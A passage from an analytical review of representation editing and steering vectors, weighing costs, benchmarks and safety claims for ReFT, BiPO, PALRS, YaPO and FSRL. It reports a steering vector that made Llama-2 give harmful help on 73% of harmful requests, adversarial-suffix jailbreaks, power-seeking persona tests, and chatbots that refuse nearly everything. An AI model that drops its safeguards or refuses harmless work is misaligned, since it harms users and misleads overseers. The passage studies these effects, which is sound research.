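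AxBench had already tried a stricter form of supervised selection, in which the concepts were fixed in advance. For each concept, the researchers used the labelled examples to find the feature that best detects it. Steering with that feature averaged 0.157, no better than the 0.165 for the original feature. Jørgensen and Hansen could choose the concept as well, so their procedure could pick concepts for which a good feature happens to exist. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) also finds that picking the features with the highest statistical scores is not the best way to steer.

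Selection does more than pick easy words, though. The features Jørgensen and Hansen selected still steered better than randomly chosen ones when given the old automatic labels. Results were also broadly similar on a layer they had kept out of the tuning. But the approach did not transfer to Llama-3.1 8B, which they could not steer well with the available autoencoder.

An average over the 50 best matches doesn't show whether a usable feature exists for the particular behaviour a developer needs. The researchers call steering "controlled damage". They recommend the method mainly for studying models and expect it to be less useful in production.

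### What inserting a concept says about alignment

Two of Jørgensen and Hansen's examples show that a steered model can score highly without behaving well. Asked how to say "good evening" in French, a model steered towards alcohol answered "Bonsoir" and added a warning about excessive drinking. Asked to name a YouTube channel about applying to graduate school, a model steered towards dinosaurs offered names for a dinosaur channel. Both answers scored 1.5 out of 2, though the unsteered model would presumably have written better ones.

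The second one got full marks for its relation to the request because the judge's instructions for that grade ask only whether the answer is on the same topic, regardless of its coherence or informativeness. AxBench therefore doesn't measure instruction-following the way IFEval does, and a good score on it doesn't support the parity claim. Prompting beat LoReFT, but this doesn't refute the claim either, because the claim is about teaching a base model to answer requests.

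AxBench measures control, meaning whether a small edit can reliably produce a chosen change without ruining the text. Alignment needs control too, but the change should usually depend on the request. For example, a model should refuse to help make a poison but still answer a question about food safety. On AxBench, the same concept belongs in every answer, which is the easiest case for a vector that adds the same thing every time. Vectors mostly trail prompting even in this case, which is a bad sign for their use on harder behaviours.

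The benchmark's three grades also don't measure side effects on safety. *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* (2026) reports that steering vectors changed how often jailbreaks succeeded and made models refuse harmless requests more often.

Suppression is closer to a real alignment problem, because developers often want a model to avoid something that users ask for. But the rules in that experiment were mostly about the form of an answer, and users don't try very hard to break formatting rules.

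### Prompting a model that has had no alignment

One reasonable objection to the prompt baseline in AxBench is that, as Jørgensen and Hansen point out, the models' developers had already trained them to follow prompts. The steering prompt trains no parameters, but it relies on earlier training that may have changed all of them. The comparison is fair for someone who already has an aligned model, because they can use a prompt. It doesn't show whether a prompt could replace the fine-tuning of a base model, which is what LoReFT was used for in its AlpacaEval test.

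*The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* (2023) introduced URIAL, which gives a base model the same prompt for every request. The prompt combines a system prompt with as few as three in-context examples, which are sample requests and answers for the model to imitate. The paper reports that the base versions of Mistral-7B and Llama-2 70B performed better with URIAL than the versions aligned by supervised fine-tuning, with or without reinforcement learning from human feedback.

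If that holds up, a few hundred thousand trained parameters is not especially few for this kind of alignment. But the claim applies to strong base models, and Llama-2 7B, the model used in the LoReFT experiments, may not be strong enough to benefit as much.

Running Llama-2 7B on AlpacaEval with a prompt of this kind would take little compute. A score near LoRA's 81.48% would mean that AlpacaEval mostly rewards a style of answering that three examples can convey. If the score were much lower, that would show that training added something the prompt could not, which would make LoReFT's result more interesting.

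At least one paper claims an advantage for steering on safety. *Steer2Adapt* (2026) combines several vectors, for qualities such as refusal, sycophancy and lawfulness, and uses a small set of calibration data to adjust the mixture to the task. It reports gains on most reasoning and safety tasks across three models, and better results than prompt-based baselines. As with LoRA on AlpacaEval, it matters how much tuning those baselines received. A prompt chosen with the same calibration data would be a stronger baseline than one written once and never revised.

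## What costs does the parameter count leave out?

A prompt has no trained parameters, but someone has to write it, and the model has to process it with every request. Trained edits also require work and computation that their parameter counts don't include. The abstract of *ReFT* describes LoReFT as 15 to 65 times more parameter-efficient than LoRA. The conclusion omits "parameter" and calls it that many times "more efficient than LoRA", which suggests savings in time, memory or money.

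The table below shows those savings for the instruction-following experiment on Llama-2 7B. The epoch counts are the published ones, and the LoReFT file size is that of the released chat model. The other figures are calculated from the sizes of the model and the interventions.

| | Full fine-tuning | LoRA | LoReFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained parameters | 6.74 billion | 8.39 million | 262,176 |
| Operations per token, one pass | 40.4 billion | 27.0 billion | 25.7 billion |
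| Epochs | 3 | 3 | 12 |
| Operations per token, all epochs | 121 billion | 81 billion | 308 billion |
| Memory for the model's weights | 13.5 GB | 13.5 GB | 13.5 GB |
| Memory for gradients and optimiser | 81 GB | 101 MB | 3 MB |
| Storage for each tuned version | 13.5 GB | 17 MB | 0.8 MB |

### Training time

Each training step has a forward pass, in which the model predicts the answer, and a backward pass, which traces the error back to the trainable parameters. In the forward pass, each weight takes about two operations per token, a multiplication and an addition. The backward pass takes two more to carry the error signal to the previous layer. If the weight is trainable, working out how to change it takes another two.

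For a model with N weights, full fine-tuning takes about 6N operations per token. LoRA takes about 4N because it doesn't compute gradients for the frozen weights. Its 8.4 million trained parameters add about 0.2% to that.

LoReFT also has to run the whole frozen model forwards. It then has to backpropagate the error to its earliest edit, at layer 3, so the backward pass covers about 29 of the 32 layers. The total is about 3.8N, or 5% less than LoRA. That saving comes from where the edits are, not from their low parameter count. A LoRA that left the first three layers alone would save about as much.

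The extra epochs add far more computation than this saves. LoReFT's final training run took nearly four times as much computation as LoRA's and about two and a half times as much as full fine-tuning.

LoReFT's training run took 18 minutes because it used only 1,000 examples. At the same speed and with the same number of epochs, training on the full dataset would take about 19 hours. A LoRA would also train quickly on 1,000 examples.

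The training objective can also affect training time more than the parameter count does. Bao and colleagues report that training one steering vector on Gemma2-2B took about 1.5 minutes when the objective was to make the example answers more probable, and up to eight minutes when it compared pairs of answers, though the vector was the same size. Similarly, *ReFT* describes DiReFT as faster to train than LoReFT, although the two are the same size at equal rank.

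### Memory during training

Llama-2 7B's weights take up 13.5 GB at two bytes each. Training also needs a gradient for every trained parameter, and *ReFT* uses the AdamW optimiser, which keeps two running averages for each one. If the gradient and both averages are four-byte numbers, they add 12 bytes per trained parameter.

Full fine-tuning needs 81 GB of memory on top of the weights, which is more than the largest GPU used in *ReFT* can hold. LoRA cuts this to about 0.1 GB, so the whole job may fit on one GPU. LoReFT cuts it to 0.003 GB, but the weights still take up 13.5 GB, so the total is less than 1% smaller than with LoRA.

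Both low-parameter methods also have to store intermediate results from the forward pass for the backward pass. These can take up many gigabytes. Their size depends on how many examples the model processes at once and how long those examples are, and hardly at all on the number of trained parameters.

### Storage

The small parameter count does reduce storage, but this matters mainly to someone who keeps many versions of a model. A company with 10,000 customers, each with their own fine-tuned version of Llama-2 7B, would need 135 TB for full copies, 168 GB for LoRAs of the size in the table, or about 8 GB for LoReFTs. Only the LoReFTs would fit in one GPU's memory beside the model.

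The difference in memory hardly matters for a single version of the model. Llama-2 7B's KV cache takes about half a megabyte per token, so the LoRA uses about as much memory as 32 tokens of text.

The 20-fold saving also depends on the LoRA's rank. At rank 1, the same LoRA would take up about 1 MB, close to LoReFT's 0.8 MB. A 100-token steering prompt takes up less than a kilobyte as text, so a prompt would be the best choice if storage were the only concern.

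### Running the tuned model

A trained LoRA can be merged into the original weights, so it adds no delay when the model runs. LoReFT can't be merged this way because it edits the residual stream itself, where there is no weight matrix to absorb the edit. It also changes only some tokens, whereas a changed weight would affect all of them. The software therefore has to interrupt the model and insert the edit while it runs.

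*ReFT* reports a test of how much time its interventions add to text generation. The researchers inserted LoReFT units into LLaMA-7B and timed the generation of 256 tokens. The units were untrained, which is enough for measuring speed. Higher ranks and more layers added more time. Rank-8 units in ten layers, acting only on the last prompt token, added about 0.05 seconds.

This delay is at most 3% of the generation time. An A100 GPU can read about two terabytes of memory per second, and it has to read all 13.5 GB of weights for each new token, so generating 256 tokens one at a time takes at least 1.7 seconds.

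The ten edits take about two million operations, while generating the text takes more than three trillion, so the added arithmetic is too small to explain even the 0.05-second delay. Most of the delay probably comes from the software that inserts the edits. The researchers used their own research library, so the delay could be quite different in software built to serve many users at once.

Bao and colleagues calculated how much computation adding a steering vector takes, but did not time it. Adding a vector to one token in Llama-2 7B takes 4,096 additions, or about one operation for every three million the model already performs. They also state that editing four prompt tokens takes 1/37 as much computation as editing every token. That is correct for a 20-token prompt and a 128-token answer (148 / 4 = 37), but both amounts are far too small to notice.

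A developer can build some representation edits into the model permanently. If the software adds the same vector v with the same factor α to every token after a given layer, the developer can store αv as a bias, a fixed vector added to the output of that layer's last matrix. Llama models have no bias there, so the software has to support one. This doesn't work for vectors added only to prompt tokens, because the bias would also affect the generated tokens.

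RED can be built in too, although *ReFT* notes that editing every token increases RED's inference burden. If W is the last matrix in a layer's per-token network and x is its input, RED's scale s and shift b give

s ⊙ (Wx) + b = (diag(s)W)x + b

where diag(s)W is W with each row multiplied by the matching entry of s. The developer can replace W with this matrix and store b as a bias. The merged model does almost no extra work.

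Merging stops being useful when a developer serves many versions at once, because a merged model contains only one of them. If 64 users are each waiting for an answer from a different LoRA, the GPU has to read about 1.1 GB of LoRA parameters for every new token, in addition to the 13.5 GB of shared weights, an increase of 8%. A prompt-only LoReFT uses its parameters only while the model processes the prompt, so the GPU doesn't have to read them again for the rest of the answer.

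That advantage was the reason Lanpouthakoun and colleagues studied prompt-only editing. It disappears when the edit also has to act on the answer, as DiReFT's did in their IFEval and long-writing tests.

### The running cost of a prompt

Prompting, by contrast, requires no training but adds computation to each request. In an example from Bao and colleagues, adding a 100-token steering prompt to a 20-token request makes the model process six times as many tokens before it starts to answer. Generating each token then takes only about 0.4% more computation, because the model has 100 extra earlier tokens to attend to. If the request is 16,000 tokens, the steering prompt accounts for less than 1% of the initial processing.

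This calculation assumes that the model processes the steering prompt again for every request. If the prompt always comes first and never changes, the software can save its keys and values and reuse them. For Llama-2 7B, this takes 52 MB of memory, about three times as much as the LoRA, and removes most of the extra computation. A steering vector would still need slightly less computation.

### Data and the search for settings

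The parameter count also leaves out the cost of the training examples. GPT-4 had to rate all 256,000 answers in UltraFeedback before anyone could train on the best ones. This cost is the same for LoRA, LoReFT and full fine-tuning.

Steering vectors need less data, but a better training objective can require more. To train on pairs of answers, Bao and colleagues had GPT-4o mini write a second answer to each of AxBench's training requests, leaving out the concept being steered. This doubled the number of answers.

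Very small training sets often rely on earlier work. In an appendix, *ReFT* trains a 32,772-parameter LoReFT in under 30 seconds on five examples to imitate GOODY-2, a chatbot that refuses almost every request. The answers in those examples came from GOODY-2 itself. Meral and colleagues' first steering vectors also relied on earlier work, since they imitated existing LoRAs.

The parameter count also leaves out the search for settings that precedes the final training run. In *ReFT*'s instruction-following search, a 12-epoch trial on all 52,000 examples would take about four-fifths as much computation as the final run, so even ten such trials would take about eight times as much.

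LoRA needs a search too, over ranks, matrices and learning rates. *ReFT* argues that LoReFT adds only the choice of which positions to edit. That is roughly right, but in the instruction-following search, the position choices alone multiply the number of combinations by eight. *ReFT* also lists the size of the search space as a reason it did not fully explore what the method can do.

Settings found for one method don't always carry over to a similar one. On arithmetic, LoReFT worked best with rank 8, edits to all the layers, and the same unit for the first and last tokens, while DiReFT worked best with rank 16, edits to only eight layers, and separate units. Settings can carry over to a larger model, though. The researchers used LoReFT's 7B settings on the 13B model without further tuning, and with this kind of reuse, one search can serve several runs.

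### Choosing a steering factor for every vector

After training a steering vector, a developer usually has to run another search to choose the factor that scales it, because a factor that is too small has no effect and one that is too large ruins the text. On Gemma-2, this search covered 14 values between 2 and 50. The best value differs from vector to vector, so the developer has to repeat the search for each one.

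Bao and colleagues estimate that choosing the steering factor takes hundreds of sampled answers per vector. AxBench's procedure needs at least 70, because it tries each of 14 factors on five requests, and each answer gets three grades. Choosing this one number therefore takes about as many answers as training the whole vector, which used 72. For one of AxBench's lists of 500 concepts, the procedure takes 35,000 answers and 105,000 grades.

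Training the factor together with the vector avoids this search but requires a larger one beforehand. Bao and colleagues count five settings to tune instead of four. With four candidate values for each setting, that means up to 4⁵ − 4⁴ = 768 extra runs for each layer of each model. They divide 768 by the 14 factors otherwise tried for each vector, and conclude that their method requires less tuning overall after about 55 vectors.

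That estimate assumes that a training run takes no longer than trying one factor. On Gemma2-2B, a training run takes between 1.5 and eight minutes, while trying one factor means generating and grading a few short answers. If a training run takes ten times as long, the break-even point rises to about 550 vectors, more than AxBench has in one list. On the other hand, the 768 runs cover every combination, and a sensible search would try far fewer. Joint training makes sense for someone who needs hundreds of vectors for the same layer, but for a single vector, trying 14 factors is much faster.

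### Parts that the count leaves out

Some methods depend on a large component that other researchers trained beforehand. In *The Anatomy of Alignment*, Ferrao, van der Lende and colleagues (2025) froze Gemma-2 2B and a sparse autoencoder for one of its layers, then trained a "lightweight adapter" on UltraFeedback preferences. For each token, the adapter selects which of the autoencoder's features to strengthen or weaken, and the autoencoder converts those adjustments into a change to the hidden representation.

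The adapter and the autoencoder are both large. For each feature, the adapter has a row of 2,304 trained weights, which matches the model's width. In one experiment, the researchers switched off 26,534 features, so the adapter has at least 61 million trained parameters. That is seven times as many as the LoRA on Llama-2 7B, for a model less than half the size. The autoencoder's encoder and decoder each have a matrix as large as the adapter's, which adds at least 122 million frozen parameters.

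Ferrao and colleagues present their method as a way to study what preference training changes, not as a rival to full fine-tuning, so its size doesn't undermine their main purpose. But the method is "lightweight" only compared with retraining the whole model, and they also had to try different layers and sparsity settings for each model.

The work of training an autoencoder matters less if one already exists, because many projects can share it. Google had released suitable ones for Gemma-2. For a model without one, a developer would first have to train an autoencoder, and also label its features to choose them by meaning. The same applies to AxBench's autoencoder vectors, which need no further training but come from a trained autoencoder.

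A parameter count can leave out parameters trained in the same experiment. In the GLUE tests, *ReFT* adds a classification head, a small network that turns RoBERTa's final representation into a label, and trains it together with the intervention. The published parameter percentages exclude this head. On RoBERTa-base, the LoReFT intervention has about 19,000 trained parameters, while a standard head for choosing between two labels has about 592,000.

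The published share for LoRA is too small to include a head either, so the paper counts parameters the same way for both methods. LoRA has 16 times as many trained parameters as LoReFT when the head is left out of both counts, but only about 1.5 times as many when it is included. The Llama experiments are unaffected because those models answer in text and have no such head.

### Matching the measure to the claim

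The right measure of cost depends on what someone claims to have made cheaper.

| Claim | Suitable measure |
|---|---|
| The method is cheap to train | Total GPU time, including the trials that chose the settings |
| It runs on modest hardware | Peak memory during training |
| It makes many versions affordable | Storage per version, and speed when users of different versions share a GPU |
| It adds no delay | Time per answer, against a merged LoRA and a saved prompt |
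| It needs little supervision | Number of examples and judge grades, including those used to choose factors |
| The change to the model is simple | Trained parameters, with any frozen components listed beside them |

On Llama-2 7B, LoReFT has a clear advantage over LoRA only in the third row. That advantage is larger for someone who serves thousands of versions and smaller if the LoRA has a lower rank. For a developer who wants one aligned model, a merged LoRA takes about as much memory to train as LoReFT, needs fewer passes through the data at the published settings, and adds no delay.

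The parameter count is the main measure only in the last row, and even there it leaves out part of the method. TinyLoRA's 13 trained parameters, for example, work only with frozen directions taken from the model's own weight matrices.

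## What do the claims about safety and human preferences test?

Several papers claim that editing hidden representations can make a model safer or bring it closer to what people prefer. *Personalized Steering of Large Language Models* (Cao, Zhang et al., 2024) introduced BiPO, which trains a steering vector on pairs of opposing answers. *Toward Preference-aligned Large Language Models via Residual-based Model Steering* (La Cava and Tagarelli, 2025) presented PALRS, which computes a vector from 100 such pairs without any training. *YaPO* (Bounhar, Elbadry et al., 2026) applied BiPO's training objective to the features of a sparse autoencoder. FSRL, from Ferrao and colleagues, also works on sparse autoencoder features, through a trained adapter.

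These papers mean different things by a better model:

| Method | What it learns | Where the labelled answers come from | What counts as better |
|---|---|---|---|
| BiPO | one vector, by training | mostly model-written answers that show a behaviour or its opposite | GPT-4's grades, fewer harmful answers, multiple-choice truthfulness |
| PALRS | one vector, by subtracting averages | right and wrong answers to maths or coding problems | more problems solved |
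| YaPO | one number per autoencoder feature | Gemini's answers to questions about everyday customs | accuracy and an LLM judge's scores |
| FSRL | an adapter that adjusts features for each token | UltraFeedback answers ranked by a reward model | lower loss on the ranked pairs |

A reward model is a network trained to predict how highly an answer would be rated. Models wrote or ranked most of the answers in the table, so the results are only indirect evidence about what people prefer.

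### How BiPO trains a vector

BiPO was a response to a problem with contrastive activation addition (CAA), a difference-in-means method. CAA takes multiple-choice questions, appends the letter of one answer or the other, and averages the difference in the letter's hidden representation. Cao and colleagues noticed that the letter often didn't match what the model went on to write. One question was whether to keep some buried gold or report it. When they appended the letter for keeping it and added CAA's vector, Llama-2 Chat 7B still recommended honesty. They found this mismatch in every training example in their data on harmful requests.

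BiPO trains on complete written answers instead. It minimises

loss = −log σ(dβ[log(p(r⁺ | h + dv) / p(r⁺ | h)) − log(p(r⁻ | h + dv) / p(r⁻ | h))])

The answer r⁺ shows the behaviour and r⁻ shows the opposite. Each fraction compares an answer's probability with and without the vector v. The function σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and β, which is 0.1 here, controls how far the steered model may drift from the original. At each training step, d is randomly either 1 or −1. When d is 1, training adds v and adjusts it to make r⁺ more probable relative to r⁻. When d is −1, training subtracts v and adjusts it to do the reverse.

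A single vector can therefore push the model toward or away from a behaviour. The researchers trained a separate vector for each behaviour on 307 to 700 examples. On Llama-2 Chat 7B, they added the vector to every token at layer 15.

### Asking a model whether it wants power

For the persona tests, Cao and colleagues asked the model questions such as whether it would want to be President of the United States. GPT-4 graded the answers from 1 to 4, with higher grades for more of the risky behaviour. The average grades for Llama-2 Chat 7B were:

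| Behaviour | Vector subtracted | No vector | Vector added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seeking power | 1.20 | 1.67 | 2.38 |
| Seeking wealth | 1.25 | 1.46 | 1.89 |
| Accepting less helpful, harmless and honest goals | 1.30 | 1.50 | 1.62 |

The vectors clearly change the answers in both directions. But the model's grade was already close to the minimum of 1 without them, so the test could show little improvement in safety.

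Answers also score better when they object firmly. On power-seeking, an answer gets a 1 only if it clearly rejects the power offered, while a neutral discussion of the ethics gets a 2. With the vector subtracted at double strength, Llama-2 replied that it's not a good idea to want to be president. That reply fits the description of a 1, though it would be odd advice for someone considering a political career.

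These grades measure the attitudes the model expresses in conversation. They are weak evidence about what it would do if it controlled a computer or a bank account and had an opportunity to gain power.

### Why more refusals don't make a model safer

The most direct safety test in the BiPO paper uses AdvBench, a set of harmful requests, with 320 requests for training and 100 others for testing. GPT-4 judged whether each answer gave the user harmful help. "Freeform" is another untrained vector, computed from written answers instead of letters.

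| Test on Llama-2 Chat 7B | No vector | CAA | Freeform | BiPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful requests, vector added | 0% | 0% | 0% | 73% |
| Harmful requests with an adversarial suffix, vector subtracted | 16% | 16% | 3% | 0% |

An adversarial suffix is a string of text that an attacker optimises to make the model comply. Subtracting BiPO's vector reduced the number of successful attacks from 16 in 100 to none, which is too large a change to be chance. The gap between BiPO and Freeform is only three requests and could be chance. Adding the vector had a larger effect, making the model give harmful help on 73 of 100 requests that the original model had always refused.

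The defensive result is hard to interpret because the training and test requests were all harmful. Cao and colleagues paired each training request with a stock refusal, such as an apology followed by "I cannot fulfill your request," and a helpful answer from a copy of Llama-2 that they had fine-tuned to comply. Nothing in training discouraged the vector from producing refusals to harmless requests too, and a model that refused everything would have matched BiPO's perfect test score.

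*ReFT* reports imitating GOODY-2, a chatbot that refuses almost everything, with only five examples and 32,772 trained parameters. If the imitation held up against the suffixes, it would also bring the attack success rate to about 0%, but hardly anyone would want to use it. *ReFT* presents the imitation as a demonstration of learning from few examples and does not claim that it is safer.

An over-refusal test, made up of harmless requests that resemble dangerous ones, would distinguish the two. Such requests include how to kill a frozen computer program or which cleaning products are unsafe to mix. A good model answers these and still refuses the harmful ones. Researchers can then report both the share of harmful requests answered and the share of harmless requests refused.

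Even a small increase in refusals of harmless requests can matter, because most users have no bad intentions. Suppose that 100 out of 100,000 requests are attacks, and that a vector reduces the attacks' success rate from 16% to 0%, preventing 16 harmful answers. If the vector also makes the model refuse one more harmless request in every hundred, it causes 999 unnecessary refusals. That may be worthwhile if the harmful answers are dangerous enough, but a developer needs to know both effects to decide. *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* found that steering can increase refusals of harmless requests.

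Testing two steering methods at a single steering factor each isn't enough to compare them, because a larger factor usually makes the model refuse more requests, both harmful and harmless. A fair comparison would test each method at several factors and check which method produces fewer harmful answers at the same rate of unnecessary refusals.

Cao and colleagues checked for side effects using 1,710 MMLU questions. Adding or subtracting the persona vectors changed Llama-2's accuracy by at most half a percentage point. But they tested only the persona vectors, not the vector that defends against attacks. A multiple-choice test would also be a poor way to detect unnecessary refusals, since the model only has to pick an option.

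Wu and colleagues call their RePS vectors resilient to prompt-based jailbreaks, but the attacks targeted only unwanted concepts and formatting rules, not dangerous requests.

### Recognising a good answer and writing one

Cao and colleagues also trained BiPO on 327 questions from TruthfulQA and tested it on 409 others. They report a substantial improvement in truthfulness. But the test only measures the probability the model assigns to the true answers, so the model never has to write one.

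FSRL shows how far that can be from writing a good answer. Ferrao and colleagues trained their adapter on preference pairs and compared it with full fine-tuning on the same kind of data. They fully fine-tuned the 2B model themselves and used another team's published model at 9B. The win rates are length-corrected scores on AlpacaEval 2.0, judged by Gemini 2.5 Flash.

| Model | Preference loss | TruthfulQA | GSM8K | Win rate |
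|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2 2B, original | 6.99 | 55.8 | 53.5 | 8.5% |
| Gemma-2 2B, full fine-tuning | 2.19 | 61.4 | 4.4 | not reported |
| Gemma-2 2B, FSRL | 2.58 | 56.1 | 7.1 | 1.0% |
| Gemma-2 9B, original | 6.09 | 61.0 | 75.7 | 34.7% |
| Gemma-2 9B, full fine-tuning | 2.74 | 59.4 | 77.8 | not reported |
| Gemma-2 9B, FSRL | 2.46 | 62.1 | 0.0 | 0.2% |

On the 9B model, FSRL has the best preference loss and the best TruthfulQA score, but it solves none of the maths problems and loses almost every comparison on AlpacaEval. In one published example, an FSRL model lists Broadway actors without spaces between the words. A developer who looked only at preference loss and TruthfulQA would have chosen FSRL and missed these failures.

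YaPO's main experiment shows a milder version of the same problem. Bounhar and colleagues wanted Gemma-2 2B to follow the customs of a particular country, including when the user's dialect was the only clue. They tested this with multiple-choice questions and with written answers that an LLM judge scored out of 10. These are the averages for two of the five languages, over prompts that named the country and prompts that didn't:

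| Method | Portuguese, multiple choice | Portuguese, written | Arabic, multiple choice | Arabic, written |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 24.1% | 5.49 | 19.3% | 3.00 |
| CAA | 41.0% | 2.60 | 20.0% | 2.10 |
| BiPO | 28.9% | 5.87 | 22.5% | 3.10 |
| YaPO | 41.7% | 5.62 | 25.0% | 3.27 |

CAA scores within a point of YaPO on the Portuguese multiple-choice questions, but it halves the original model's score on written answers. YaPO does best overall, though its improvement on written answers is small and BiPO beats it in Portuguese. The methods compared with YaPO are all steering vectors, so the results don't show how a LoRA trained on the same answers would do.

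The evidence for YaPO's broader safety claims is weaker. According to the abstract, the method generalises to hallucination, jailbreaks, wealth-seeking and power-seeking. In the supporting experiment, the average score over those four tasks was 1.65 without steering, 1.68 with BiPO, 1.76 with YaPO and 1.90 with CAA. CAA, which uses untrained vectors, therefore did better than both methods that train them, although Bounhar and colleagues add that it is more sensitive to the choice of steering factor.

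A high score may mean worse behaviour here. The tasks come from BiPO, where a higher grade means more hallucination or more desire for power. If Bounhar and colleagues kept that scale, the highest-scoring method made the model behave worst. They introduce the experiment as a check on whether their cultural vectors are too specialised, so it is unclear whether they trained new vectors for these behaviours. The results may show that the model can be steered, but they don't establish that steering made it safer.

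The hallucination test may have the same weakness as a test made only of harmful requests. The BiPO paper's example question is whether NATO is a rock band with members from 30 countries. If the other questions also contain false claims, a model could score well by denying every claim. Adding questions with true claims would reveal this, much as harmless requests reveal that a model refuses too often.

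### What a preference loss rewards

FSRL's low loss and unusable text are compatible because the loss only compares answers that already exist. Ferrao and colleagues used SimPO, a preference-training method with the loss

loss = −log σ((β/|y⁺|) log p(y⁺) − (β/|y⁻|) log p(y⁻) − γ)

where y⁺ is the preferred answer, y⁻ is the rejected one, and |y| is an answer's length in tokens. The loss falls when the preferred answer becomes more probable per token relative to the rejected one. It can fall even if both become less probable, as long as the rejected answer loses more. Nothing in the formula requires the model to write either of them.

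Many preference-training methods add a penalty for moving too far from the original model, but SimPO relies on a low learning rate instead. Ferrao and colleagues suspect that the low learning rate was not enough to keep their adapter from moving the model too far. Their full fine-tuning of the 2B model also ruined its maths score, so the damage at that size can't come only from editing representations.

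To find out what the adapter had learned, the researchers switched off its edits to groups of features. The 2B model's loss rose from 2.58 to 5.12 without the edits to features about punctuation, lists and other matters of style, but only to 2.63 without the edits to features about ethics, honesty and other alignment topics. Per feature, the style edits mattered about 37 times as much as the alignment edits on the 2B model, and between five and six times as much on the 9B model.

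A language model sorted the features into these groups, and it agreed only moderately with a human on which ones concerned alignment. Ferrao and colleagues recalculated the ratios assuming that every wrongly included feature had no effect. Style still mattered about 22 times as much on the 2B model and three times as much on the 9B.

They then trained new adapters that could not use the style features. The 9B model's win rate rose from 0.2% to 5.6% and its maths score from 0 to 18.6, both far below the original model. TruthfulQA scores rose by four points on the 2B model and by less than one on the 9B. So the style edits caused some of the damage, but preventing them did not produce a well-aligned model.

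Ferrao and colleagues also conclude that a fixed steering vector can't represent preferences as varied as those in UltraFeedback. They averaged the difference between preferred and rejected answers over 1,000 pairs and added the resulting vector to Gemma-2 2B. The lowest loss was 5.64, or 5.39 when they computed the vector from autoencoder features, while FSRL's loss was 2.58.

The published settings are β = 10 and γ = 5. With these, a model that found both answers in every pair equally probable per token would have a loss of log(1 + e⁵), or about 5.01. The original model's loss of 6.99 is higher because the loss heavily penalises strong preferences for the wrong answer. The fixed vectors lowered the loss, but it stayed above 5.01. They could have lowered it partly by weakening the model's preferences between the answers.

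This is good evidence against averaged vectors for this task. Ferrao and colleagues extend the conclusion to trained vectors such as BiPO's without training one. That is risky because trained vectors did more than twice as well as averaged ones on AxBench with Gemma-2 9B.

One other piece of evidence comes from a simple linear classifier trained to distinguish preferred answers from rejected ones using the hidden representations. At the best layer, it was right only 54.75% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. That suggests no single direction separates good answers from bad ones. But the classifier learned from only 800 examples, each with 2,304 numbers, so it may have had too little data to find such a direction.

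FSRL did succeed in its intended role as an auditing tool, because it revealed a weakness in the training signal that the loss and the truthfulness score did not.

### When the preferred answer is the correct one

PALRS is the clearest case of a paper whose title is broader than its experiments. La Cava and Tagarelli wanted preferences with an objective answer, so they used correct and incorrect solutions to maths and coding problems. They tested the resulting vectors on shortened versions of GSM8K and of HumanEval, a set of programming problems.

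The steering vector is the difference between the mean representations of right and wrong answers, rescaled to the length of the average representation of the right answers and multiplied by a steering factor. The best runs used factors between 0.2 and 0.8, so the edit is large. At a factor of 1.0, performance dropped on all five models tested.

La Cava and Tagarelli compared PALRS with SimPO and DPO, two methods that train on the kind of data PALRS uses. The table shows the fraction of problems solved. The scores for the trained models are derived from the leads they report for PALRS.

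| Model | GSM8K: original | GSM8K: DPO or SimPO | GSM8K: PALRS | HumanEval: original | HumanEval: SimPO | HumanEval: PALRS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1B | 0.34 | 0.41 | 0.41 | 0.38 | 0.43 | 0.48 |
| Llama 3B | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.67 |
| Llama 8B | 0.72 | 0.75 | 0.82 | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.45 | 0.41 | 0.53 | 0.15 | 0.18 | 0.23 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.77 | 0.52 | 0.55 | 0.60 |

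PALRS never does worse than the methods it is compared with, but DPO and SimPO barely changed most of these models. The published settings suggest that this is because training had hardly begun. La Cava and Tagarelli used 100 pairs for PALRS and 100, 1,000 and 10,000 for DPO and SimPO, but at their batch sizes, the training amounts to only about 9, 16 and 39 updates. For DPO, the first 5, 10 and 20 of those were a warm-up, during which the learning rate was still climbing to its full value.

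PALRS relied on more than a sample of 100 pairs. La Cava and Tagarelli also searched for the best random seed (which determines the sample), token position, layer and steering factor for each model and task. They recommend tuning the factor on held-out data but describe no such split for their own results. If they chose these settings by benchmark score, the published scores are too high. They report that PALRS took 25 seconds on Llama 8B and DPO took 2,444 seconds, but the 25 seconds appear to cover making one vector and not the search.

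The conclusion calls PALRS a "safer and consistently superior alternative" to DPO and SimPO. In context, "safer" means that PALRS never scored below them. The experiments include no harmful requests. The closest thing to a safety test is TruthfulQA, used to check for side effects. Most of the vectors left TruthfulQA scores nearly unchanged, but the maths vector lowered Llama 3B's score from 0.48 to 0.45.

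### The one comparison with LoRA

Only one of these experiments compares a tiny intervention with LoRA on a safety-related behaviour. In an appendix, Cao and colleagues trained a rank-8 LoRA with DPO on their power-seeking data and tested it on 100 questions. They report that BiPO produced a much wider range of behaviour than the LoRA, with fewer trained parameters.

The LoRA was trained for two passes through the data and the BiPO vector for 20. With 642 examples and a batch size of four, that is about 320 updates for the LoRA and 3,200 for the vector.

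The researchers also trained the LoRA only to increase power-seeking, then tried to reverse its effect by flipping the sign of its weights. This gave BiPO an advantage, because it trains its vector to work in both directions. Someone who wanted a less power-seeking model would instead train a LoRA with the preferred and rejected answers swapped. The appendix doesn't report that experiment, so the result shows that a vector is easier to reverse than a LoRA, but not which would make the model safer.

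## Does the behaviour hold outside the test?

BiPO's power-seeking vector moved Llama-2's average grade in the intended direction, but an average can move that way even if the vector makes some answers worse. *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (Tan, Chanin and colleagues, 2024) measured the effect on each question separately. For several behaviours, the steering vector had the opposite of its intended effect on almost half the questions.

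### One vector, many inputs

Tan and colleagues used 40 sets of multiple-choice questions, mostly about a model's personality and its attitude to risky behaviour. For each set, they computed a CAA vector from the hidden representations of the two answer labels. They then added it to Llama-2 Chat 7B and Qwen-1.5 Chat 14B at seven strengths, from −1.5 to 1.5, and recorded

m = logit(answer showing the behaviour) − logit(other answer)

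A logit is the raw score a model gives a token before converting the scores to probabilities. If the vector works on a question, m rises as the strength increases, but on the failed questions it fell.

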